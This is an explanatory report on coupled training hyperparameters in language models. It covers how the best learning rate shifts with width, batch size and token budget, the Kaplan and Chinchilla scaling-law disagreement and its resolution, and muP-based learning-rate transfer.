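# Entangled training hyperparameters: why changing one factor of a training run means retuning others

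## Why a comparison that changes one setting can mislead

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training a machine-learning model, such as the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model's weights. To test whether a change helps (a larger network, say, or a cleaner dataset), researchers usually train one model with the change and one without, and keep all other hyperparameters the same. This is sound if the change doesn't affect the best values of those hyperparameters, but in language-model training it often does. Two settings are coupled, or entangled, when the best value of one depends on the value of the other. If a researcher changes one and keeps the other fixed, the result reflects both the change and the resulting mistuning of the other setting.

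### What a training run consists of

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. At each step, the computer takes a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate multiplies the size of that move. The weights barely move by the end of the run if the learning rate is too small, but they overshoot if it is too large, and the loss can increase sharply.

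An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into moves, and the standard one for language models is AdamW. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so that weights with large and small gradients move at comparable speeds. Separately, it shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, which is weight decay. In the common form, as in the software library PyTorch, the update of a single weight w is

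w ← w − η·g − η·λ·w

where η is the learning rate, g the rescaled gradient and λ the weight-decay coefficient.

For example, *What's in a Tree?* (2026) trained transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers that each output one vector of numbers per token. The length of that vector is the model's width (here 64 to 2,048), and the number of layers is its depth (here two or four). Each run took 16,024 steps, with a batch of 256 sequences of 128 tokens, or 32,768 tokens, per step. The run's token budget, the total number of tokens processed in training, was therefore about 525 million, or roughly one epoch (one full pass through the training text). The learning rate followed a schedule, rising during the first 1% of steps (the warmup) and then falling along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Unless qualified, "learning rate" means this peak.

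A training run's token budget equals its batch size in tokens times its number of steps, so changing the batch size also changes at least one of the other two. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps if the token budget is fixed, and doubles the token budget if the number of steps is fixed.

### Interaction and confounding

In the statistics of experimental design, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, as when raising the learning rate helps a narrow model and hurts a wide one. Two influences are confounded when they vary together, so that their effects cannot be separated using the data.

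In a one-factor grid, one factor varies across runs and every other setting stays fixed. Each combination of the factors under study is a cell. When the factor interacts with the learning rate, the best learning rate differs between cells, so the distance between the fixed rate and the best rate changes along with the factor. This confounds the comparison, even though the learning rate itself never varies.

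Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Write L(v, h) for the final loss of variant v under settings h, and h₀ for the frozen settings. There are two different gains that B might show over A:

- fixed-settings gain: L(A, h₀) − L(B, h₀)
- tuned gain: min over h of L(A, h), minus min over h of L(B, h)

A team that will train with h₀ regardless needs the fixed-settings gain, but one that will tune its settings before the final run needs the tuned gain. Researchers make a mistake when they measure the fixed-settings gain and report it as the tuned gain, usually by writing something like "wider models are better" without stating the settings.

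Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, sorts hyperparameters by their role in a given experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the experimenter must optimise over to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, so any conclusion comes with the caveat that they were not varied. In the guide's example, an experiment tests whether adding layers lowers the error. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, so the experimenter tunes it separately for each depth. The guide adds that fixing a setting does more harm the more strongly that setting interacts with the factor under study.

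### An invented example

How large can the damage be? The following numbers are invented, to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that for a model of width w the final loss is

L(w, η) = F(w) + 0.01·(log₂ η − log₂ η\*(w))²

where η\*(w) is the best learning rate at that width and F(w) is the floor, the loss at that best rate. The bracket counts how many doublings separate the chosen rate from the best one. Plotted against the logarithm of the learning rate, the loss is a bowl.

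Suppose the floor at width 2,048 is 0.10 below the floor at width 256, so the true gain from widening (the tuned gain) is 0.10. Suppose also that the best learning rate at width 2,048 is one-eighth of the best rate at width 256. A researcher tunes the rate at width 256 and uses the same rate at width 2,048. The wide model then trains at eight times its own best rate, or three doublings above it, which adds 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to its loss. The measured gain is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and the researcher concludes that width hardly matters.

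The error depends entirely on where the frozen rate happened to sit:

| Frozen learning rate | Penalty at width 256 | Penalty at width 2,048 | Measured gain (true gain 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the best rate for width 256 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Best rate for width 256 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Midway between the two, in doublings | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.10 |
| Best rate for width 2,048 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 |

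So depending on the learning rate, a comparison of the same two models can show that widening hurts, has a negligible effect, has its true effect, or has nearly double its true effect. The midway row is correct only because both curves of loss against learning rate have the same shape, so the penalties cancel. A researcher can't know this without sweeping the learning rate at both widths.

Now flatten the bowl. With a curvature of 0.0005 in place of 0.01, the rate tuned at width 256 costs the wide model 0.0045, and the measured gain is 0.0955. Nobody would draw a different conclusion from that. Much the same happens if the curvature stays at 0.01 but the best rate moves by only half a doubling, at a cost of 0.0025. The error is the curvature times the square of the shift, and if either is small enough a one-factor grid is fine. ("Small enough" is relative to the gain in question: an error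 of 0.0045 would swallow a true gain of 0.005.)

### How realistic the bowl is

The quadratic shape has empirical support. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 randomly chosen configurations in each of three scenarios: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. Near the best settings, their results fit a quadratic surface plus normally distributed noise from the random seed. The region where this held was large, covering between 34% and 57% of the scores. However, they inferred the shape from the distribution of random-search scores and did not trace a curve for each setting, so their evidence supports a quadratic shape in general but doesn't show how steep it is along the learning rate. Outside that region, the quadratic may not hold. A fixed learning rate that makes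 one variant diverge hurts performance far more than a quadratic would predict.

The best evidence that the two gains can conflict comes from comparisons of training data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to testing every dataset under identical settings for the sake of fairness. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web corpus and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original corpus did better at one learning rate, and the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one. They also mixed web text that a quality filter rated higher with text it rated lower, in six proportions. The 70:30 mixture did best at a learning rate of 0.003, but when they tuned the rate for each mixture, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of the 50:50 mixture.

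Their explanation starts from a single gradient step. To second order, a step at rate η changes the loss on held-out text by about −η·a + (η²/2)·b, where a measures how well the training gradient lines up with the held-out gradient and b depends on the curvature of the held-out loss. Two datasets give the same change at η = 2(a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂), so if that number is positive, their ranking switches there. Below that rate the better-aligned dataset reduces the loss more, and above it the dataset with the smaller b does. A real run has thousands of steps, so this is intuition rather than proof, but it suggests the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, which is to compare datasets on small models at a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models trained at fixed settings and a larger, individually tuned model rose from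 below 0.75 at standard rates to above 0.92 at rates under 0.0001. The method preserves the order of the datasets but not the size of the gaps between them, and the larger models had at most a billion parameters.

Failing to retune a setting sometimes raises the loss very little. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) studies looped models, which apply the same layers several times. One setting is how many of those passes the gradient is computed through. Keeping the value that was best for a short run raised the loss of a longer run by only 0.002 to 0.003. In that comparison, however, the researchers did retune the learning rate for the longer run, and it halved from 0.016 to 0.008.

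### The main couplings

An early general statement of the problem dates from 2015, when Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, gave it the name CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They had in mind mainly the input features of deployed systems, where a shift in one input alters the use that a model makes of all the others, but they extended the principle to hyperparameters and learning settings. As a warning it is a good one. As a guide to designing experiments it is too strong, because nobody can retune everything, and some couplings are much tighter than others. These are the ones that matter most for language models:

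| Coupled settings | Why the best value moves |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and width | In a wider layer more weights move at once, so the same step per weight changes the layer's output more; the best rate usually falls |
| Learning rate and token budget | The best rate for a short run is often too high for a long one |
| Learning rate and batch size | A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which usually permits a larger step |
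| Weight decay and learning rate | In the common form of AdamW each step shrinks a weight by the product η·λ, so changing η changes the decay as well |
| Schedule and run length | A decay planned for one number of steps is unfinished, or over too early, at another |
| Token budget and parameter count | For a given amount of computation, more parameters leave fewer tokens, and the best split changes with scale |
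| β and learning rate | In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, β is usually read as the pull towards the starting model; the learning rate also affects how far the model moves |

The weight-decay row follows by arithmetic from the update rule, and the schedule row nearly does too. Stopping the run from *What's in a Tree?* halfway leaves its learning rate at about 55% of the peak, instead of the planned final 10%. *Lecture 11 Cheat Sheet*, a set of course notes on tuning, also warns that the choice of run length interacts strongly with tuning the decay.

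Researchers have proposed explicit formulas for the learning-rate rows, but not all of them agree. The best-known family of rules for width is muP, or maximal update parameterisation. Under the rule in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the rate for the hidden layers scales with width to the power −3/4, so making the model eight times wider cuts the rate by a factor of 4.8. A power of −1, as in the invented example, would cut it by a factor of eight. On run length, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings do not carry over from one token budget to another without adjustment. Batch size is the least settled of the three. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes disagreement in the literature over whether the best batch size depends on total computation or on the token budget alone, and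 its own method avoids the question by using the batch size that makes the best use of the hardware.

The effects of coupled settings can also cancel. In the recipe of *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026), doubling the depth doubles both the width and the batch size. The batch-size rule multiplies learning rates by the square root of the batch ratio, and for one class of weights the width rule divides them by the same factor. The best learning rate for those weights therefore stays the same, even though width and batch size have both changed. For the other weights, only the batch-size rule applies, so their learning rates rise.

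The row on tokens and parameters differs from the others because there may be no neutral value to hold fixed. Wang and colleagues trained at 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from the Chinchilla scaling study. At that ratio, a model with 125 million parameters gets 2.5 billion tokens and a model with a billion parameters gets 20 billion. Training both on 2.5 billion tokens would leave the larger model with only 2.5 per parameter. Keeping the ratio at 20 makes the larger model's run eight times as long, so the learning rate and schedule may need retuning.

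## Choosing token budgets for models of different sizes

Researchers training models of different sizes have to decide whether "the same training" means the same number of tokens, the same number of tokens per parameter, or the same amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOPs, so changing N means changing D, the compute, or both.

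Suppose a small model has 100 million parameters and a large one has a billion, and the large one trains on 20 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Depending on the rule, the small model gets anywhere from 2 billion tokens to 200 billion. A formula that predicts the loss from N and D gives an idea of how much this matters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted this one to 240 training runs:

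L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the token budget grows.

| Held equal | Tokens for the small model | Its tokens per parameter | Compute, large ÷ small | Predicted advantage of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 billion | 200 | 10 | 0.44 |
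| Tokens per parameter | 2 billion | 20 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Compute | 200 billion | 2,000 | 1 | 0.24 |

The large model's run is identical in every row. Its apparent advantage varies by a factor of nearly four because the small model's training changes.

Training both models on the same number of tokens shows what a larger network gains from the same text, which is the right comparison when text is scarce. At a fixed batch size, both runs also have the same number of steps, so they can share a schedule length. But the small model sees 200 tokens per parameter, while the large one sees 20. If the two later respond differently to fine-tuning, for example, the cause could be their difference in size or the small model's tenfold higher ratio of tokens to parameters.

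Using the same number of tokens per parameter for every model works well for a team that wants to forecast a big run from small ones, because training data grows in proportion to model size. But it can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model also trains on more text. Of the larger model's predicted advantage of 0.91, 0.44 comes from the extra parameters and 0.47 from ten times as much text.

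Comparing models at equal compute shows which size to train on a given budget, and the answer depends on the budget. In the table, where each run uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the large model has the lower loss. With a tenth of that compute, the small model would train on 20 billion tokens and the large one on 2 billion, and the formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the small model (2.97 versus 3.00). At this smaller budget, a model with 300 million parameters would have a lower loss than either, at 2.89. The designer therefore needs to test several sizes at each budget, enough to see the loss fall and then rise again as model size increases.

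### The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

The best-known dispute about token budgets is over how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the compute-optimal model size, the one with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, grows as compute to the power 0.73, and that the matching token budget grows as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would be about 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both powers were about 0.5, so with ten times the compute, model size and token budget should each grow about 3.2 times.

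Under the first law, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about two-thirds with every tenfold increase in compute, while under the second it stays at roughly 20. Developers had been following the first law. They trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on about 1.1 tokens per parameter.

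Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. First, they trained each size for four run lengths and picked the lowest loss at every level of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted a formula of the kind shown above to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

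That third estimate disagreed with the other two. At large scale it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the same team recommended and used about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data for 240 of the runs from a published scatter plot, working out each loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the formula. They got an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, which agree with the other two methods. The original fitting program had stopped before it converged, as one of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed. The reported confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 had suggested a problem, because an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refit removes an inconsistency in the Chinchilla results, but it doesn't explain why Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73.

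To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. But it also had a different optimiser, a higher peak learning rate, a smaller batch and a more precise stored copy of its weights, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of model size and token count. In a smaller test, the optimiser and precision changes lowered the loss on their own. A cleaner comparison trained two models with 10²¹ FLOPs each, one near the size that each law recommended. The model with 2.8 billion parameters beat the one with 4.74 billion. However, both models used the same peak learning rate.

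### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow faster than data partly because of their learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with a 3,000-step warmup and a cosine decay that ended after about 131 billion tokens, and they used losses measured partway through. At 10 billion tokens, the learning rate in such a run has barely begun to decay, so the loss is higher than in a run whose schedule ends there. This made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments showed that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent relating optimal model size to compute.

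Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked by repeating the Kaplan study and correcting its settings step by step. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. Their starting point was the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly. (The published 0.73 includes a later adjustment for a batch size that was too large for small models.)

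| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb data | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Also scaling the warmup with model size | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
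| Matched decay dropped; batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned by size | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model turns its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. Omitting it removes 8% of the parameters from the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained and 94% from the smallest. This makes small models appear far smaller than they are, which steepens the fitted line of model size against compute.

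Kaplan and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size. The best token budget for small models was close to that or below it, so these models had to train for longer than was efficient just to finish the warmup. This inflated the measured best token budget at low compute. The budget then grew only slowly as compute increased, so it looked as if additional compute should go mostly into parameters. Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

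Porian and colleagues next gave every run its own learning-rate decay, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised, but the exponent moved by only 0.03. Tuning the optimiser by model size closed the gap. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, small models had reached their best token budget in only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues swept the batch size, the learning rate and β₂ (which controls how many past steps AdamW averages over to estimate the size of the gradient) on small models, then extended the trends to larger ones. The 5-million-parameter model got a batch of 20 sequences and a learning rate of 0.013, while the 901-million-parameter model got 640 sequences and a rate of 0.0024. With this tuning and a constant learning rate after warmup, the exponent was 0.50. Matched decay still lowers the loss, and by more at larger scale, but the 0.5 exponent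 doesn't depend on it.

On RefinedWeb, the corrections lowered the exponent by 0.34 in total. Of this, 0.21 came from no longer keeping the warmup, batch size and optimiser settings fixed across model sizes. The other 0.13 came from counting the last layer, which fixed a bookkeeping error unrelated to coupled settings. The split would probably shift if the corrections were made in another order, but the fixed settings clearly contributed to the disagreement.

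The last step may be circular, because Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter and then found that the best ratio was close to 20. Settings tuned at one ratio could favour that ratio. They think the effect is small, because the original settings had favoured high ratios, where small models at least got enough steps. A reanalysis of their sweep also suggested that the effect is small. Their runs were also much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

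Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how parameters are counted. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and rewrote it in terms of parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). They then simulated models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used and fitted a power law. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, even though the simulated data followed Chinchilla's law. In a small experiment with five models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

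They also found that, without decay, choosing the best learning rate for each size instead of using one rate for all sizes lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. With the best rates, using several decay lengths per size instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues expected.

Porian and colleagues have the best-supported account, because they worked at roughly the scale of the Kaplan study and changed its settings one by one on two datasets. Pearce and Song independently agree with them about counting, tuning the learning rate and decay. How much the warmup contributed to the published figure of 0.73 is less clear, since Pearce and Song come close to it by changing only the counting. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned settings but restored both the old counting and the old warmup. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation,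 the schedule, was partly right if read broadly, since a schedule includes its warmup. However, the only schedule experiment they offered as evidence varied the decay.

### Estimates of the best ratio since 2025

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is not always 20. If the loss has the form E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the best ratio varies as compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the ratio is nearly constant only because the fitted values of α and β happen to be nearly equal, and its level depends on A and B, which can change with the data and the training recipe. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of about 10 to 12 on two web datasets, with no clear trend as compute grew.

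Papers still disagree on whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with scale, even when they analyze the same collection of training runs, Farseer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, which keeps the ratio constant. *Skaling* (2026) estimates the optimum without assuming a formula for the loss and finds that the ratio falls as compute to the power −0.14 or −0.15, or nearly 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. This decline is far gentler than the Kaplan law implied. The disagreement matters most for extrapolation. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, ten times beyond the data, the falling trend gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula fitted to the same runs gives about 380. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) also finds a falling ratio, but for molecules instead of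 ordinary text, and with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

For a grid of small models, the exact number of tokens per parameter often makes little difference, because the loss is flat near the optimum. According to the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, training with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs at 10 or 40 tokens per parameter raises the loss by less than 0.01 compared with 20. Training at 2 tokens per parameter raises it by about 0.07.

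The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on how each is counted. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant across tokenizers, so a tokenizer that packs more text into each token needs fewer tokens per parameter. Looped models reuse their layers, so they need more compute per stored parameter than standard models. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) therefore tunes the training settings for each architecture and then searches for that architecture's best ratio, using five model sizes at each compute budget. The looped models did best with slightly more tokens per stored parameter than the standard one, so using the same ratio for every architecture would have put them at a small disadvantage.

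Many developers now train models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A designer who wants to predict how a change in data or architecture will affect such a model should include some cells at high ratios, since the ranking of variants at 20 tokens per parameter may not hold at 1,900.

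## Carrying a learning rate to a wider or deeper model

Models of different sizes usually differ in width and depth, and the best learning rate depends on both. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the best learning rate for a plain transformer was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024. These values are rough because the sweep tried rates about a factor of three apart. Still, a grid of runs across these widths with the rate fixed at 0.003 would train the widest model at about ten times its best rate.

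Sweeping the learning rate at every width would fix this, but a sweep on the largest model can take many times as much compute as training it once. Hyperparameter transfer uses less compute by tuning a small proxy model and converting the result for the large one. The conversion depends on the parameterisation, a set of rules for how initial weights and learning rates change with model size. The standard parameterisation, the default in common software, gives wider layers smaller initial weights but uses one learning rate for every layer at every width. Under muP, the learning rates of some layers fall as width increases.

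### Why the best rate falls with width

Take a hidden layer with n inputs. Each of its outputs is a sum over those inputs:

y_i = Σ_j W_ij·x_j

Suppose every input x_j is +1 or −1. Before training, the weights are random with mean zero and variance 1/n, so a typical weight has size 1/√n. The n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows as √n instead of n. The output therefore has a typical size of √n × 1/√n = 1, whatever the width.

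Now take one step with Adam, which is AdamW without the weight decay. For a single training example, the gradient for weight W_ij is δ_i·x_j, where δ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with output y_i. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so on the first step every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate η:

ΔW_ij = −η·sign(δ_i)·sign(x_j)

For the same input, the output then changes by

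Δy_i = Σ_j ΔW_ij·x_j = −η·sign(δ_i)·Σ_j |x_j| = −η·sign(δ_i)·n

The effects of the weight changes on the output add up rather than cancel, because each weight moves in a direction that depends on its own input. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first step changes each output by 0.256 at width 256 and by 2.048 at width 2,048, although the output's size is about 1 in both models. Dividing the wide model's learning rate by eight brings the change back to 0.256.

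Real batches contain many examples, so an update lines up only partly with any one input. The general argument needs two assumptions about how well things line up, which Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write as formulas. Let X hold the layer's inputs for a batch, let Y = WX be its outputs, and let ‖·‖ be the square root of the sum of squared entries. The assumptions are:

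- update alignment: α_ΔW = ‖ΔW·X‖ / (‖ΔW‖·‖X‖) stays constant as n grows
- weight alignment: α_W = ‖W·X‖ / (‖W‖·‖X‖) shrinks as 1/√n

The relative change in the layer's output is

‖ΔY‖ / ‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW / α_W) · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

Under the assumptions, the first factor grows as √n. The second grows as η√n, because Adam moves every weight by about η while the typical initial weight shrinks as 1/√n. Their product grows as η·n, so it stays constant only if η is proportional to 1/n.

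If updates aligned with the inputs no better than random weights do, the first factor would stay constant and the learning rate would need to fall only as 1/√n. The right exponent therefore depends on how much alignment develops in real training.

### The muP rules

An embedding's learning rate can stay the same as width grows. The embedding looks up one vector per token rather than summing over more inputs as the model widens, so a step changes each entry of that vector by about η at any width. The output layer sums over n inputs, so its learning rate falls as 1/n.

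muP also starts the output layer with smaller weights. Its derivation assumes that training shifts the final hidden vector in directions that line up with the output layer's initial weights. If those weights had the usual size of 1/√n, the sum over n of them would grow as √n. Weights of size 1/n, with variance 1/n², prevent that.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, give the rules for Adam. The last two columns apply them to a move from width 256 to width 2,048:

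| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate | Variance at 2,048 relative to 256 | Learning rate at 2,048 relative to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Constant | Constant | Same | Same |
| Hidden weights | 1/n | 1/n | One-eighth | One-eighth |
| Output weights | 1/n² | 1/n | One sixty-fourth | One-eighth |

If the best rate at width 256 is 0.008, the wide model's embeddings keep that rate, and its hidden and output weights train at 0.001. Biases and normalisation-layer gains follow the table's embedding row. The table's rules don't work for models that use the same weights for the embeddings and the output layer. For those models, an equivalent version of muP leaves the output weights' variance and rate unchanged and divides the output layer's result by eight.

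muP also changes attention, the part of a transformer that compares a query vector with key vectors from other positions. The standard formula divides each query-key dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. muP divides by d instead, because queries and keys become correlated during training. This matters only if the wider model has query and key vectors with more entries, rather than just more attention heads.

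Lowering a single learning rate for the whole model is a poor substitute. Dividing the rate by eight throughout would protect the hidden layers but slow the embeddings to an eighth of their former speed. Yang and colleagues found that, even at its best single rate, a standard transformer of width 8,192 did worse than its muP counterpart.

### From a small proxy to a large model

In practice, the procedure has four steps:

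1. Build the rules into the model and the optimiser, with a base width at which they match the standard settings.
2. Run a coordinate check. Train models of several widths for a few steps and record the average size of the entries in each layer's output vectors. These sizes should stay about the same as width grows. If one grows steadily or shrinks towards zero, there is probably a mistake in the code.
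3. Sweep the learning rate on a narrow proxy, along with other settings such as the scale of the initial weights.
4. Convert the best values with the rules and train the large model once.

When Yang and colleagues ran the check on a standard transformer, the output scores and attention scores grew with width after a single step, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. The check can also catch small mistakes. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found that their implementation failed it because of one wrong rule for ε, the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.

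A learning rate can still transfer when a model fails the check. Seo and colleagues studied models that mix transformer layers with state-space layers, which process text through a running summary instead of attention. Every parameterisation they tried failed the check on these hybrids. Yet with the original muP rules, the best base learning rate was the same at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 for all seven architectures they swept. Passing doesn't prove transfer either, because the check covers only a few steps. It tests the code, so testing transfer requires a learning-rate sweep at a second width.

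The proxy can't be arbitrarily small. Yang and colleagues got reliable transfer in language models with a width of at least 256, four layers, batches of 32 sequences, 128 tokens per sequence and 5,000 steps. Very short query and key vectors made the results noisy, so they suggest keeping their length at about 32 even when the rest of the model shrinks. They also suggest starting the output and query weights at zero, which removes a random initial difference between narrow and wide models. They don't expect dropout or weight decay to transfer, because the right amount of regularisation depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model.

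### How well it worked

The original experiments of Yang and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much tuning a small proxy can replace.

| Target model | Proxy | Tuning runs | Cost of tuning | Result with transfer | Result it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | 64 | The same as five runs of the target | Median translation score of 35.33 | 35.00, from tuning the target directly at equal cost |
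| BERT-large, a text-encoding model, 350 million | 13 million | 256 | About one full run of the target | Loss of 1.683 | 1.731, with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 467 | 7% of the target's run | Loss of 1.98 | 2.03, with the original settings |

In the translation and BERT experiments, they also copied the proxy's settings to the target without muP, and training diverged.

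The GPT-3 experiment is the largest but the weakest as a comparison. By mistake, the baseline used a different method of encoding word positions. The transferred model also ran at higher numerical precision, after its first attempts diverged, and followed a different learning-rate decay. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap of 0.05. The translation experiment is much smaller, but it compares two ways of tuning the same model with the same amount of compute, and the researchers repeated the whole search 25 times.

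Yang and colleagues also compared models that differed only in width. In the standard parameterisation at a low learning rate, wider models did better, but this no longer held at width 2,048. At a high rate, wider models did strictly worse. With muP, wider models did at least as well as narrower ones at every stage of training, apart from noise. So widening can appear to hurt in real training runs, as it does in this report's invented example.

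They went further and argued that muP is the only parameterisation that allows transfer across width. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, found otherwise. They trained tens of thousands of transformers at 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They compared four parameterisations, each with a single learning rate for the whole model and with separate rates for embeddings, hidden layers and the output layer. In some runs they also tuned a constant multiplier for each of those three layer types at width 1,024 and reused it at every other width. These are the losses of the largest models trained with Adam, each at the best base rate from its own sweep:

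| Parameterisation | Single rate | Per-layer rates | Per-layer rates with tuned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| muP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

Everett and colleagues argue that the earlier GPT-3 comparison was unfair because the muP model had per-layer learning rates and tuned multipliers, while the standard model had neither. A similar comparison favours muP, with a loss of 2.599 against 2.625. When both models have per-layer rates and tuned multipliers, the standard parameterisation has the lower loss, 2.572 against 2.599.

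Their recommended recipe keeps the embedding rate constant and scales the hidden and output rates as 1/n, as in the muP table. The main difference from muP is that the output layer keeps its larger, standard initial weights. The per-layer learning rates therefore seem to matter more than the rest of muP. With this recipe, the best base rate fell by only about 10% from width 256 to 2,048 (it scaled as width to the power −0.05), which is too small a change to matter in most learning-rate grids.

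The same experiments also tested the 1/n scaling. Everett and colleagues measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means that the terms cancel as if random and 1 means that they all add up. Within the hidden feed-forward layers, alignment varied during training but never exceeded 0.8, which suggests that 1/n might be too steep. So they also tried scaling the hidden rates as 1/√n. The muP model's loss improved slightly, to 2.590, but only after a fresh sweep at that width. The best base rate was no longer stable, and in three of the parameterisations it fell as a power of width, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69. Combined with the 1/√n already in the rule, this meant that the best hidden rate fell slightly faster than 1/n. Someone who tuned a small model under the 1/√n rule would therefore have picked a rate too high for the large one.

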